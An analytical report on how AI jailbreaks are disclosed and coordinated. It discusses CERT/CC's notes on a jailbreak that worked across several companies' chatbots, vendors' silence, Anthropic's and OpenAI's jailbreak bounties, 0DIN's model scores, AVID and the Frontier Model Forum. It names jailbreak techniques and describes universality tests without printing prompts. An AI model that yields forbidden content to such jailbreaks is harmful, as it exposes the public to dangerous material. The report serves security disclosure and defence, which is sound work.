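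Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt", whereas a narrow jailbreak depends on a particular question or context. Anthropic tests for universality by giving participants a fixed set of harmful questions. In an early version of the test, participants tried to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten questions in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months.

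Anthropic then ran a challenge on a demonstration version of Claude from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. So the filters could be beaten, but only with a great deal of effort. The challenge ended less than a month before CERT/CC notified Anthropic of the April case, so the company had recent experience of judging jailbreaks from outsiders.

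A further round, with rewards of up to $25,000, ended on 18 May 2025. Anthropic (2025) replaced it four days later with a programme for its new Claude Opus 4 model, and began taking reports of universal biology jailbreaks from people outside the programme. By March 2026 the top reward was $35,000. Finders apply through a form, and those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live filters in place. Anthropic has sole discretion over what qualifies, and pays more for jailbreaks that draw out more detailed and accurate answers.

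OpenAI adopted a similar test while continuing to exclude jailbreaks from its public bounties. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced that July, invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. For the next model, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required the prompt to work from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. It offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions.

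In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier rounds. A company might raise a reward because nobody has claimed it or because it considers the danger greater, so the amount alone is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

These programmes show that a provider can handle jailbreaks much as it handles other flaws, with a defined target, a test for success and a reward, but they might not have helped Kuszmar or Liddle. The bounty rules call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on many questions put to one company's model. The April jailbreaks were notable for being transferable, meaning that they worked on many companies' models. A jailbreak can have either property without the other. CERT/CC published no evidence that Inception could get detailed answers to a set of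 biology questions, and it rated both jailbreaks as low in severity. Neither company's published terms offer anything extra for a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's chatbot.

Non-disclosure agreements can also limit where a finder may report a jailbreak. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign one, and without the company's consent they may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme, even one it has already fixed. On a plain reading, a participant who found that the same prompt worked on Gemini would need permission before telling Google or CERT/CC. Under its disclosure policy for ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic encourages finders to report to every affected organisation and promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. OpenAI's biology bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons for secrecy about biological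 weapons, but the agreement makes it harder to warn other providers about the jailbreaks that matter most.

By late 2026 a finder could also enter a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### How a notice from CERT/CC can miss the right team

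A coordinator with no contact at a company would probably start with its security.txt file, a standard file for listing a website's security contacts. In April 2025, OpenAI's file listed its Bugcrowd page and the address disclosure@openai.com. The Bugcrowd rules prohibit jailbreak reports on that page. The email address was a better choice, but the rules mention it only as the place to send research papers on model safety and related subjects.

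Even if a notice about Inception reached the security team, an employee following the company's rules might close it or suggest the feedback form, because reports about the content of a chatbot's answers are out of scope. The report could be sent through the form, but that wouldn't give the people who read it access to VINCE, where CERT/CC is waiting for an answer. Unless somebody on the security team adds a colleague who works on the model, nobody who can see the case will be able to investigate the jailbreak or retrain the model.

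The security team would also struggle to choose a status, because the company's own rules put jailbreaks out of scope. An employee might not feel authorised to pick "Affected" or "Not Affected", which would leave the entry at "Unknown". This is one way a notice could fail, but there is no public record of which team at OpenAI or any other provider received the March and April notices.

Anthropic's security policy gives an address for reporting jailbreaks, usersafety@anthropic.com, so a member of its security team who read the policy would know where to forward CERT/CC's notice. The policy promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the promise is in a section about vulnerabilities, so a finder can't be sure it applies to an email about a jailbreak. Legal protection is also uncertain, because Anthropic offers safe harbor for research that follows the policy, but the policy's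 scope excludes "adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone for sending a report it had invited, but OpenAI's explicit promise is clearer.

In its policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw shared by several AI services to report it separately to each affected organisation. For Inception, that would have meant eight reports under eight sets of rules, and CERT/CC exists partly to spare finders this work. Anthropic also asks finders not to tell a "third party" about a flaw before the company gives written notice, and the policy makes no exception for coordinators such as CERT/CC. According to a note beside the rule, Anthropic only wants to coordinate timing, so it probably didn't intend to prevent reports to coordinators, but a cautious finder could still read the rule as forbidding them.

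Since then, both companies have added channels but kept the split. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams can now pass reports to each other, which should help when only one team recognises a flaw. Neither bounty accepts ordinary jailbreaks, so the change won't help with those.

Anthropic now has at least five places to send a jailbreak. Its disclosure policy gives the user-safety address, while the security bounty rules it published in May 2026 give modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. It also has an open form for universal biology jailbreaks and the bounty that finders must apply to join. In 2026 it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get dangerous cybersecurity help from its Claude Fable 5 model. A specialist with a serious biology jailbreak has better options than in 2025, but someone with a general-purpose jailbreak like Inception would still have to send an email, after choosing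 between the two addresses.

### Is a transferable jailbreak different?

The providers' best argument for excluding single jailbreaks is practical, since anyone who can use a chatbot can look for one and small changes in wording produce many variants. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, researchers averaged nearly 900 chat interactions each in about a week. Anthropic made its spring programme invite-only so that it could respond to submissions "with timely feedback", which implies that it couldn't have done so for everyone. Results are also unstable, so a provider may be unable to reproduce a jailbreak by the time someone reads the report.

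Checking a claim also takes work. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion was right, its staff had to investigate outputs from a different model before they could dismiss the claim.

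The complaint about numbers does not apply to transferable jailbreaks, because far fewer jailbreaks should work on eight services than on one, and a single report gives eight companies something to investigate. The report also shows each provider that a competitor's chatbot failed in the same way, which the provider can't easily learn from its own users.

A prompt that works on several companies' models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one version, which partly answers the complaint about instability. But CERT/CC didn't publish success rates, so the eight successes could still have been lucky. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, and a provider could address this problem by setting a similar threshold for jailbreaks.

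The other two objections remain. A user who jailbreaks eight chatbots still affects only his or her own sessions, so Google's argument about impact is no stronger or weaker. The lack of a direct fix may be a bigger problem when the weakness appears across the industry. These are arguments against calling the jailbreak a conventional security flaw and against paying a bounty for it, but they don't explain why a company should be unable to receive the report and reply.

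OpenAI has handled such reports individually when it trusted the source. From May 2025, the month after CERT/CC's note, its staff met the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about once a week while the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI reviewed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute and changed its products in response to some of them. The institute had special access and agreed working arrangements, which an independent finder lacks. CERT/CC could supply some of that trust, since it already rejects reports with weak evidence. A provider could agree to accept jailbreak reports from CERT/CC without opening its security bounty to everyone who gets a chatbot to misbehave.

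## Does the silence show that providers were unprepared?

The six "Unknown" entries in the April note are weak evidence that AI providers were unprepared, because companies with decades of experience handling software flaws often get the same label. The written rules that kept jailbreaks out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security channels are better evidence. The silence would be stronger evidence if AI providers were much quieter about jailbreaks than other vendors are about ordinary flaws. Three other CERT/CC notes from 2025 allow a rough comparison.

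### How often do vendors stay "Unknown"?

The largest of these cases concerns HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data. In August 2025 CERT/CC reported that an attacker could make many servers cancel requests but keep working on them. The server stops counting a cancelled request towards its limit, so the attacker can add more until the server is overloaded. CERT/CC lists 119 vendors in the note, about two-thirds of them with the status "Unknown".

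The January 2025 note on Rsync, a widely used tool for copying files between computers, drew many informative answers. CERT/CC lists 18 vendors as either Affected or Not Affected by the first of the six flaws in the note. The CSAF file behind this count has no "Unknown" status, so the count can't show what share of the vendors never answered.

| CERT/CC note | Vendors listed | Affected | Not Affected | Unknown |
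|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rsync, January 2025 (first flaw) | At least 18 | 6 | 12 | Not in the file |
| AI chatbots, April 2025 (Inception) | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| HTTP/2, August 2025 | 119 | 12 | 28 | 79 |
| Password managers, October 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Six of the seven AI providers were listed as Unknown, a higher share than the two-thirds of HTTP/2 vendors, but seven is a small number. If each provider had the same two-thirds chance of being listed as Unknown and acted independently, six or more of the seven would be listed that way about a quarter of the time.

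This comparison may make the AI providers look better than they should. CERT/CC's list in the HTTP/2 case was broad, including PayPal, Philips and Cricket Wireless, and some of the silent companies may have had nothing to report. In April, by contrast, CERT/CC named a vulnerable service from every vendor on the list.

The April silence looks more unusual against a narrower group, the six organisations whose products have their own CVE identifiers in the HTTP/2 note. The note lists four of them (Apache Tomcat, Eclipse, Netty and Red Hat) as Affected and the other two (IBM and F5) as Unknown. But a product often gets its own identifier because somebody responsible for it has already dealt with the flaw, so these six aren't typical vendors either.

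IBM and F5 also show how little the label "Unknown" can mean. The flaw in their products was understood well enough to have identifiers, yet CERT/CC has neither a status nor a statement from them. Cloudflare is also listed as Unknown, although CERT/CC links to a Cloudflare blog post about how the company's earlier defences stopped the attack. Cisco is still listed as Unknown even though it sent a statement explaining that its products might be affected through other companies' software.

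The same vendor may answer in one case and not in another. F5, NetBSD and Synology gave a status for Rsync but are listed as Unknown for HTTP/2. GNU wget, a free download tool, is also Unknown for HTTP/2 but answered "not affected" in a July 2026 CERT/CC case, according to a post on the security mailing list oss-sec (2026). These vendors evidently had some way to answer CERT/CC, so a single missing answer is poor evidence that a company has no working channel.

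Two of the silent AI providers also appear in the HTTP/2 note. Google is listed as "Unknown" there too, so its silence in April doesn't need a jailbreak-specific explanation. Meta answered "Not Affected", but not until 15 days after publication. Since Meta was able to answer CERT/CC about a conventional flaw in August 2025, it is a little more likely that its difficulty in April was with the jailbreak itself.

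The two groups differ most clearly in what they did after publication. Of the 40 HTTP/2 vendors marked Affected or Not Affected, 13 have answers dated after the note came out. Microsoft's is from September 2025, and three others are from March 2026, seven months after the note. Some of these dates may reflect edits to earlier answers, but vendors were clearly still returning to the case. The six AI providers have added nothing to the April note in more than 17 months.

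### Password managers

The password-manager case is the closest parallel to the April jailbreaks. CERT/CC's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) lists the status of all seven vendors as "Unknown" and includes no statement from any of them, although CERT/CC notified them 56 to 60 days before publication. These companies sell security products, so they had probably thought about how to receive a vulnerability report.

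In clickjacking, a malicious web page hides a button under something harmless, such as a cookie banner, so the user clicks the button without knowing it. Here the hidden button belonged to the password manager, and clicking it could make the software fill in private information. As with the jailbreaks, the weakness appeared in competing products that had no shared component for one company to repair. CERT/CC says no single party can eliminate it.

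The vendors' activity elsewhere was quite different from what their entries suggest. One of the seven, AgileBits, makes the password manager 1Password. CERT/CC notified it on 18 August 2025, and it submitted an update to the browser stores by 20 August. That is very little time to build and test such a change, so the company had probably learned of the flaw earlier from someone else.

CyberInsider's *Zero day clickjacking flaws found in password managers used by millions* reports that Dashlane had already fixed its product, while several other password managers, including 1Password, were still vulnerable. It adds that 1Password and LastPass considered clickjacking outside their control. The seven identical entries therefore include a company that had fixed the flaw, one that had released a partial defence and one that disputed its responsibility for fixing the problem.

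Judged by CERT/CC's entries alone, all seven would look unprepared. The AI providers' engineers may likewise have worked on the jailbreaks without anyone filling in a form.

But 1Password published its own advisory, which none of the AI providers is known to have done about Inception. The advisory explains which kinds of stored data the attack can expose, which versions are affected and which setting customers can turn on. In it, 1Password also admits that there is "no comprehensive technical fix". The lack of a complete fix does not justify silence, because an AI provider could still have published a careful statement about jailbreaks that explained what it had changed and what remained possible.

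### AI voice agents

CERT/CC published another note about weak guardrails in November 2025, and no vendor answered that one publicly either. Kriplani (2025) writes in the note, *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency (LLM08)*, that Retell AI's service lets customers build telephone agents with too much freedom and too few guardrails. Such an agent sounds human and needs only brief instructions, so a criminal could use it to make fraudulent calls on a large scale.

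CERT/CC notified Retell AI 87 days before publication. It notified Bland AI, Lindy and Vapi AI 62 days before, and Synthflow AI 61 days before. It lists the status of all five as "Unknown" and has no statement from any of them. Kriplani writes that coordinated disclosure "was attempted", which suggests that CERT/CC tried to work with Retell AI without success.

The case makes short notice less convincing as a general explanation for silence, since even Synthflow AI had 11 more days' notice than the AI providers that CERT/CC notified first in the spring. It is weaker evidence about those providers, because the five companies are far smaller than Google or Meta and may not have had a security team to receive the message.

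The November note also describes a different kind of flaw, which lies in how one application uses a language model. Kriplani reports no prompt that works across companies' products, whereas CERT/CC claimed in April that almost the same wording jailbroke several companies' chatbots. Retell AI's agents run on OpenAI's models, but CERT/CC didn't list OpenAI as a vendor, presumably because Retell AI decides what its own agents may do. Retell AI could limit their permissions or require a person to approve risky calls without retraining any model.

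It isn't clear what four of the five companies were supposed to answer. The note's description covers only Retell AI, and the titles of both flaws in Kriplani's machine-readable version also name only that company. Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI appear in the vendor list without an explanation of what was wrong with their products. CERT/CC may have told them more in private. If it didn't, a company that examined the report and found nothing about its own product could reasonably have ignored it.

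Across the two AI notes, 11 of 12 vendor entries are Unknown. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because no company appears in both notes and the entries for the password managers look the same.

### Why did OpenAI answer Tenable?

OpenAI responded quickly to an outside report at about the time Kuszmar says he couldn't reach anyone there. *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, by the security company Tenable, describes a way around ChatGPT's check for dangerous links. Tenable emailed OpenAI on 10 December 2024 to ask for a security contact. OpenAI asked for the report, received it and acknowledged it the same day. CERT/CC notified OpenAI of Kuszmar's Time Bandit jailbreak six days later.

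Tenable differed from Kuszmar, a freelance researcher, in at least two ways. It was an established security company, and it had found a conventional flaw, which OpenAI's security channel accepted. Kuszmar had found a jailbreak, which the channel did not accept.

Tenable says it first asked OpenAI only for a contact and sent the full report after OpenAI answered. That order suggests the type of flaw didn't prompt OpenAI's first reply, unless the first email also described the problem. Tenable's name may have helped, or Tenable may have written to an address that somebody was reading. Kuszmar hasn't published a comparable list of the addresses he tried and when he wrote to them.

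The type of flaw probably mattered more once OpenAI had seen a report. Under its rules, OpenAI would have redirected a jailbreak report to the model-behaviour feedback form, whoever had written it, but Tenable's report could stay with the security team.

Yet Tenable made little further progress with OpenAI. It asked for an update on 17 December, and on 3 January OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable then asked five more times, most recently on 4 March 2025, and its timeline lists no answer to those requests. The flaw was still unresolved when Tenable published. CERT/CC sent OpenAI its notice about the April jailbreaks on 6 March, two days after Tenable's last recorded request.

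The timeline is one side's account, and OpenAI may have been working on a fix without telling Tenable. Still, the timeline suggests that OpenAI's difficulty in early 2025 was not limited to jailbreaks. The company received a conventional report from a well-known firm within hours, then gave the firm no update for two months. If that was typical, its silence in the April case might reflect a slow security process more than a missing channel for jailbreaks.

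Separating the effects of reputation and flaw type would require two more cases from the same period: a jailbreak reported by a known firm and a conventional flaw reported by an unknown researcher. OpenAI's response to the UK AI Security Institute's reports is close to the first case. That response supports reputation as the explanation, though the institute also had a working arrangement that Tenable lacked.

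### Disclosures without CERT/CC

Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects several providers can also tell them directly, without a coordinator. In 2024 Microsoft announced a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key and said it had shared its findings with other AI providers. Microsoft was a provider itself, so its staff could describe the problem in terms a competitor's staff would recognise, and they probably knew people at some of the other companies.

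This case shows that one provider was willing to warn the others. It shows less about how the others responded, because a competitor may not answer a warning, and one that does has little reason to publish the exchange. Microsoft's contacts also would not have helped Kuszmar or Liddle, who were outsiders to all the companies.

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, announced a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry in April 2025, the same month as CERT/CC's note. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, reports that HiddenLayer claimed the technique worked on all the leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's 4o. HiddenLayer also claimed that a single prompt could work on almost all of them without changes. CERT/CC wrote something very similar about Inception.

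Tangermann doesn't report whether HiddenLayer warned the companies first, and he doesn't quote a reply from any of them. So readers can't tell whether the providers were silent, had already responded privately, or learned of the jailbreak from the news. HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in the story, since it argued that companies need additional security tools.

The providers in the April note may therefore look worse than they did in other cases partly because CERT/CC keeps a public list. It published the date it notified each company and left a blank space for a statement. Microsoft and HiddenLayer didn't have to keep such a record, so there is no comparable list where a missing answer would show.

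### Possible reasons for not answering

Some providers may have been silent because they had no suitable channel for the report. It could have reached a security team whose rules excluded jailbreaks. This explanation is best documented for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had such rules in spring 2025. It also fits Meta's later answer about HTTP/2, but it fits Google less well, since Google was silent about HTTP/2 too. Even at OpenAI and Anthropic, the written rules don't show what an employee did with an unusual message from CERT/CC.

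CERT/CC may have written to an unread inbox or to the wrong company. X is the most likely example, given the late notice and the confusion over who was responsible for Grok. CERT/CC can reach vendors. AlmaLinux, which makes free software, confirms that it learned of the Rsync flaws through CERT/CC before publication. But Linux developers have dealt with coordinators for many years, and some of the AI companies were only a few years old.

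**Short notice** could explain why X had no answer ready on 25 April, after 17 days. It is a less convincing explanation for the five companies that had 50 days. CERT/CC also gave Red Hat and the Linux distribution NixOS 50 days in the Rsync case, and both have answers dated the day of publication. Fixing a jailbreak may take longer than patching Rsync, but a vendor doesn't need a fix to say that it is investigating. In the HTTP/2 case, the makers of Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, wrote that their product was "likely to be affected" and that they were still investigating. Short notice also can't explain why the AI providers' entries are still empty in October 2026.

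A provider can fix a hosted chatbot without asking customers to install anything, so it may see no need to announce the change. CERT/CC's claim that various vendors changed their services supports this explanation. The claim is hard to weigh, though, because the wording of a "Solution" section evidently isn't always a reliable guide to what the vendors did. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the April note, used a similar sentence about "various vendors" in the HTTP/2 note, and the vendor entries there back it up. But the password-manager note, by a different author, sends readers to the vendor entries for updates that aren't there.

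If providers fixed the problem without announcing it, that also explains their silence before publication better than their silence afterwards. Fastly, which delivers web traffic for other companies, repaired the HTTP/2 flaw across its own network on 2 June 2025. Its customers had nothing to install, and an early announcement could have helped attackers find the flaw elsewhere. Fastly's answer, dated the day after CERT/CC published, gives the date of the repair and the internal release that contained it. An AI provider could have given the same details without revealing how its new filter worked. It might still have hesitated, because announcing that a jailbreak has been stopped encourages people to look for a variation that gets through.

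Disagreement over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability explains why a provider might avoid the status "Affected", but not why it would make no statement at all. A provider that considers jailbreaks a matter of model behaviour might not want to answer on a form about vulnerabilities, but it can still reply that they aren't vulnerabilities. The developers of Node.js, software for running web applications, told CERT/CC that they did not consider the HTTP/2 problem a vulnerability, and CERT/CC lists them as Not Affected. DeepSeek took much the same position on Inception.

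Some providers may have stayed silent because their lawyers worried that a plaintiff or regulator would quote the label "Affected" as an admission, especially from a note that also mentions weapons instructions. In January, OpenAI's spokesperson commented on the Time Bandit case without acknowledging any particular fault, which fits legal caution and ordinary public relations equally well. There is no direct evidence that lawyers stopped any provider from replying, and legal caution alone doesn't explain why software companies routinely accept the same label. They may find it easier because a fixed version is usually available by the time they admit the flaw.

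One explanation need not cover all six. The missing channel seems the most likely explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic, and late notice or a wrong contact for X. Google's silence may have been its normal practice, and too little is known about Mistral AI to choose an explanation. If so, the evidence that a provider was unprepared is strongest where it comes from the company's written rules, and much weaker where it is only an empty entry.

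### What evidence would tell them apart?

In its HTTP/2 note, CERT/CC gives a "Statement Date" for AMD, Broadcom and Twisted, although it lists all three as Unknown and has no statement from them. They probably submitted the form with "Unknown" selected and the text left blank, so a date may show that a vendor used the form even if it wrote nothing. In the April entries, CERT/CC gives a reply date only for DeepSeek, which suggests that the other six never submitted the form. They could still have written to the coordinators in VINCE's private messages.

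CERT/CC's records could answer more of the question, because they should show whether anyone at each company joined the case, when that person first opened it and whether the company sent a message. A company that never joined was probably hard to reach or didn't read its notices. One that joined, asked detailed questions and then published nothing had a working contact, so its silence would need another explanation, perhaps its lawyers or its definition of a vulnerability.

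The providers' records would be needed to tell the remaining explanations apart. A security ticket closed as "out of scope" would suggest that the provider had no channel for these reports, and a draft statement that was never approved would suggest legal caution. A record of a change to a model or filter soon after 6 March would support a silent fix, particularly if the finders' original prompts worked before that date and failed after it. The finders' test records could show whether the prompts stopped working.

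Future cases could also help explain the silence. If OpenAI or Anthropic promptly answers CERT/CC about a conventional flaw but not about the next jailbreak, the channel is probably the problem. If it answers neither promptly, the company is probably slow with CERT/CC in general.

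## What has been built or proposed since for flaws shared by many models?

CERT/CC may not have published a second jailbreak note covering many chatbots. Such a note would show whether providers have become better at answering CERT/CC. In the *Vulnerability Notes Database*, no title from May 2025 to late March 2026, or from mid-June to 1 October 2026, describes a jailbreak. The closest is the November 2025 note on AI voice agents, which concerns guardrails in particular applications.

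CERT/CC has continued to publish notes about AI software. In March 2026 it reported that MS-Agent, a toolkit for building AI agents, didn't properly check commands before passing them to the computer's shell, so an attacker could run code. It published three notes that year on SGLang, a program for running language models, and one on LibreChat, a chat interface. In September it added notes on three more products. Hugging Face's Transformers library saved code from a remote source before asking for the user's consent. An attacker could disable ExLlamaV3, another program for running models. Sentry's debugging assistant, Seer, ran an attacker's input with high privileges.

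These are ordinary software flaws in products that involve AI. A February 2025 case was similar, except that the attack went through a language model. Prompt injection in PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language, could make the software run an attacker's code.

We can't tell from these titles whether CERT/CC has stopped accepting jailbreaks. It may have received no more good reports, or it may have declined some or handled them without publishing. It still takes on flaws shared by many products, such as a July 2026 case about servers that use HTTP/2. It also hasn't withdrawn its two earlier jailbreak notes. When CERT/CC withdraws a note, it changes the title to "Retraction of...", as it did at least twice in 2026, and both jailbreak notes keep their original titles.

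Other organisations have meanwhile built ways to handle jailbreaks that affect many models. Mozilla's 0DIN tests jailbreaks and pays the people who find them, AVID keeps a public database of AI failures, and the Frontier Model Forum lets some of the largest AI companies warn one another privately.

### 0DIN: paying for jailbreaks and testing them

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN (the 0Day Investigative Network) in 2024 to reward people who find weaknesses in AI models. Someone who finds a jailbreak submits it to 0DIN instead of approaching each provider. 0DIN tests it on a range of models, and providers use the reports to fix their systems. Paying customers can read a report before the public.

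One entry, 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak*, has much of the detail missing from CERT/CC's April note. It covers 21 models from nine companies and lists each model's name, score, test date and "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The scores range from 50 for a small Mistral model to 95 for Alibaba's Qwen Max. All the models had to produce the same kind of forbidden content, which makes them easier to compare than in CERT/CC's note, which states only that a jailbreak works.

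The nine companies include all seven vendors in the April note. Microsoft is missing again, probably because 0DIN tested models and Copilot is a product built on them. A customer whose chatbot uses another company's model would need to know which model it is to use the scores.

0DIN's entry doesn't define the score or give a number of attempts, so a 91 may not mean that the jailbreak worked 91 per cent of the time. The score could measure how complete an answer was, and then one detailed answer after many refusals might score as highly as a detailed answer every time. The entry also has columns for five test topics, most of them empty. An empty cell could mean that the model resisted or that nobody tried, and the same is true of Meta AI's absence from CERT/CC's list for Liddle's jailbreak.

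In June 2026, almost a year after most of the tests, 0DIN tested the jailbreak on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 82 and 73. These results suggest that the technique still had some effect on models released after its discovery. CERT/CC's note contains no comparable evidence about Inception.

0DIN retested three older models at the same time, and their scores rose. Cohere's Command R went from 59 to 82, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 50 to 77 and Llama 4 Scout from 64 to 73. The developers released all three for download, so the models had probably not changed. The difference could be chance, or 0DIN may have changed its method, since it marks all the June 2026 results "Blast radius" and none of the earlier ones. Either way, if an unchanged model's score can rise 27 points between tests, a provider whose score fell 20 points after a repair couldn't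 be sure the repair caused the drop.

0DIN published the entry on 13 February 2026, at least 228 days after its first test, about five times CERT/CC's default of 45 days. A long delay gives providers time to act, but 0DIN also sells access before publication. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* offers customers "hundreds of days of early access" and at one point listed 80 public reports and 698 hidden ones, so the public could read about a tenth of them.

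There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since the subscriptions presumably help to pay finders, and a company that runs its own chatbot can use an early report to test its filters before the jailbreak spreads. But 0DIN earns more from a report that stays hidden, even though the public benefits from learning about a weakness once providers have had a fair chance to fix it. A small business or independent researcher who can't pay has to wait. Early access also gives more people working jailbreaks, so its safety depends on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers.

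0DIN's entry doesn't show when each provider was notified, whether it replied or what it changed. CERT/CC's note has notification dates and spaces for vendors' answers but, unlike 0DIN's entry, almost nothing about the tests. 0DIN also describes the jailbreak's framing in more detail than CERT/CC would, which helps defenders recognise the jailbreak but may also help others imitate it.

0DIN rates all ten jailbreaks at the top of its public list "Low" in severity, the same word CERT/CC used in April. In its longer entry, 0DIN also gives that jailbreak a separate "Social Impact Score" of level 3, "Significant Risk", because of the type of content it can produce. CERT/CC had tried to make a similar distinction when it called the jailbreaks low in severity but warned of a higher risk. Using two separate ratings makes it clearer what each one measures.

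### AVID: a public record of failures

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects and publishes evidence about failures. Its *Database* distinguishes a "report", which covers one occurrence with evidence, from a "vulnerability", which is a failure that recurs. CERT/CC's April note combined the two. Under AVID's definitions, Inception's success on a particular version of Claude would be a report. CERT/CC's claim of a "systemic weakness" would be closer to a vulnerability and would need support from many reports.

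AVID sorts reports into four types according to the strength of their numerical evidence:

| Type | What AVID requires |
|---|---|
| Issue | A judgement based on one example or a handful |
| Advisory | A judgement based on several incidents |
| Measurement | A numerical test, with its data and the measure used |
| Detection | A measurement that passes a threshold or a statistical test |

The April note would probably count as an advisory, because CERT/CC reported that the jailbreaks worked on several services but published no measurements. To count as a measurement, it would have needed the finders' test results. Readers could have seen at once from the label how much evidence supported the claim, without the label revealing either prompt.

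AVID has not yet published any new vulnerability records under its current approach. It says the definition of an AI vulnerability is still changing and that it is collecting reports first. A reader can find dozens of reports on similar jailbreaks, but AVID does not say whether they show one weakness or many, which was the hardest question in the April case.

AVID's list for 2026 includes at least 51 reports with titles that begin "Multiple Model", nearly all about jailbreaks. One of these reports covers the 0DIN jailbreak. AVID's copy (2026) classes it as a measurement and lists 19 of the 21 models, with scores from before the June tests, so the two public records differ on Command R and both Llama 4 models. The copy has no test dates, so someone who found only that version couldn't tell that the scores were old.

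AVID adds a useful distinction between a "system" and a "model". Such a label could have shown whether the finders had tested DeepSeek's own chatbot or a downloaded copy, which CERT/CC left unclear. The labels need to be applied carefully, though, and AVID doesn't explain why it calls Qwen Max and Qwen Turbo systems but Qwen Plus a model.

Reports can also pile up quickly in the database. About 50 entries from February 2026 each record a single automated test of the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Separate entries make sense for researchers who want to search by test, but a provider's security team would find them tiring to read one by one and could easily miss a serious jailbreak. CERT/CC avoids this problem by rejecting many reports, but as a result it publishes little.

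Like 0DIN, AVID includes no vendor responses in its copy. It is a good place to look up published evidence, but nothing in the copy suggests that AVID tried to bring the affected companies together before publication, as CERT/CC did.

### The Frontier Model Forum: warnings between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 28 March 2025, while CERT/CC's April case was still open, the Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement that all its members had signed (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). By then CERT/CC had notified every vendor in the case except X.

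The agreement covers information about flaws in models, attempts by outsiders to gain access to or manipulate them, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives jailbreaks as an example of a flaw. A member that learns of a jailbreak can send it to the others in confidence. They may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing their own models, improving a filter, or creating training examples that teach a model to refuse similar requests.

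The restrictions make it easier for competitors to cooperate. A company might otherwise worry that a rival would use its report in advertising, or that a regulator would treat it as an admission. The Forum also had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may arrange among themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to share whole "jailbreak repositories" as well as individual flaws. Members can then test their own models against jailbreaks that another company has collected. Sharing through the Forum also avoids some of the difficulty CERT/CC had in finding the right person, since the Forum says it brings together the teams that work on safeguards.

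The Forum says this sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. That is plausible, but the Forum has an interest in reporting success, and it gives no example of a repair or count of the jailbreaks shared. Outsiders can't check whether members share their worst failures or only those that are no longer embarrassing. CERT/CC's vendor entries are incomplete, but readers can at least see from them that six companies had published no answer.

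The Forum's stated focus on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, could also keep members from sharing some jailbreaks. Its definition of a flaw is broad enough to cover Inception, but sharing is voluntary, and a member that agreed with CERT/CC that Inception was of "low severity" might not have passed it on.

The Forum is also limited by its membership, which does not include DeepSeek, Mistral AI or xAI. In February 2026 it said that it meant to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. People who find flaws are not members either, so Kuszmar or Liddle would first have had to persuade a member company to accept a report. Kuszmar had taken Time Bandit to CERT/CC because of that same obstacle.

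### Would a legal duty to report help?

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which a law or regulation usually requires. A company must report an event that meets a legal definition of an incident, normally to a public authority. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates without harming anyone might not meet such a definition. Even if it did, other providers would hear of it only if the authority passed the report on.

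Some rules, such as one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, require companies to publish a policy for receiving reports. This helps a finder learn where to send a report, but doesn't by itself get the report to seven other companies.

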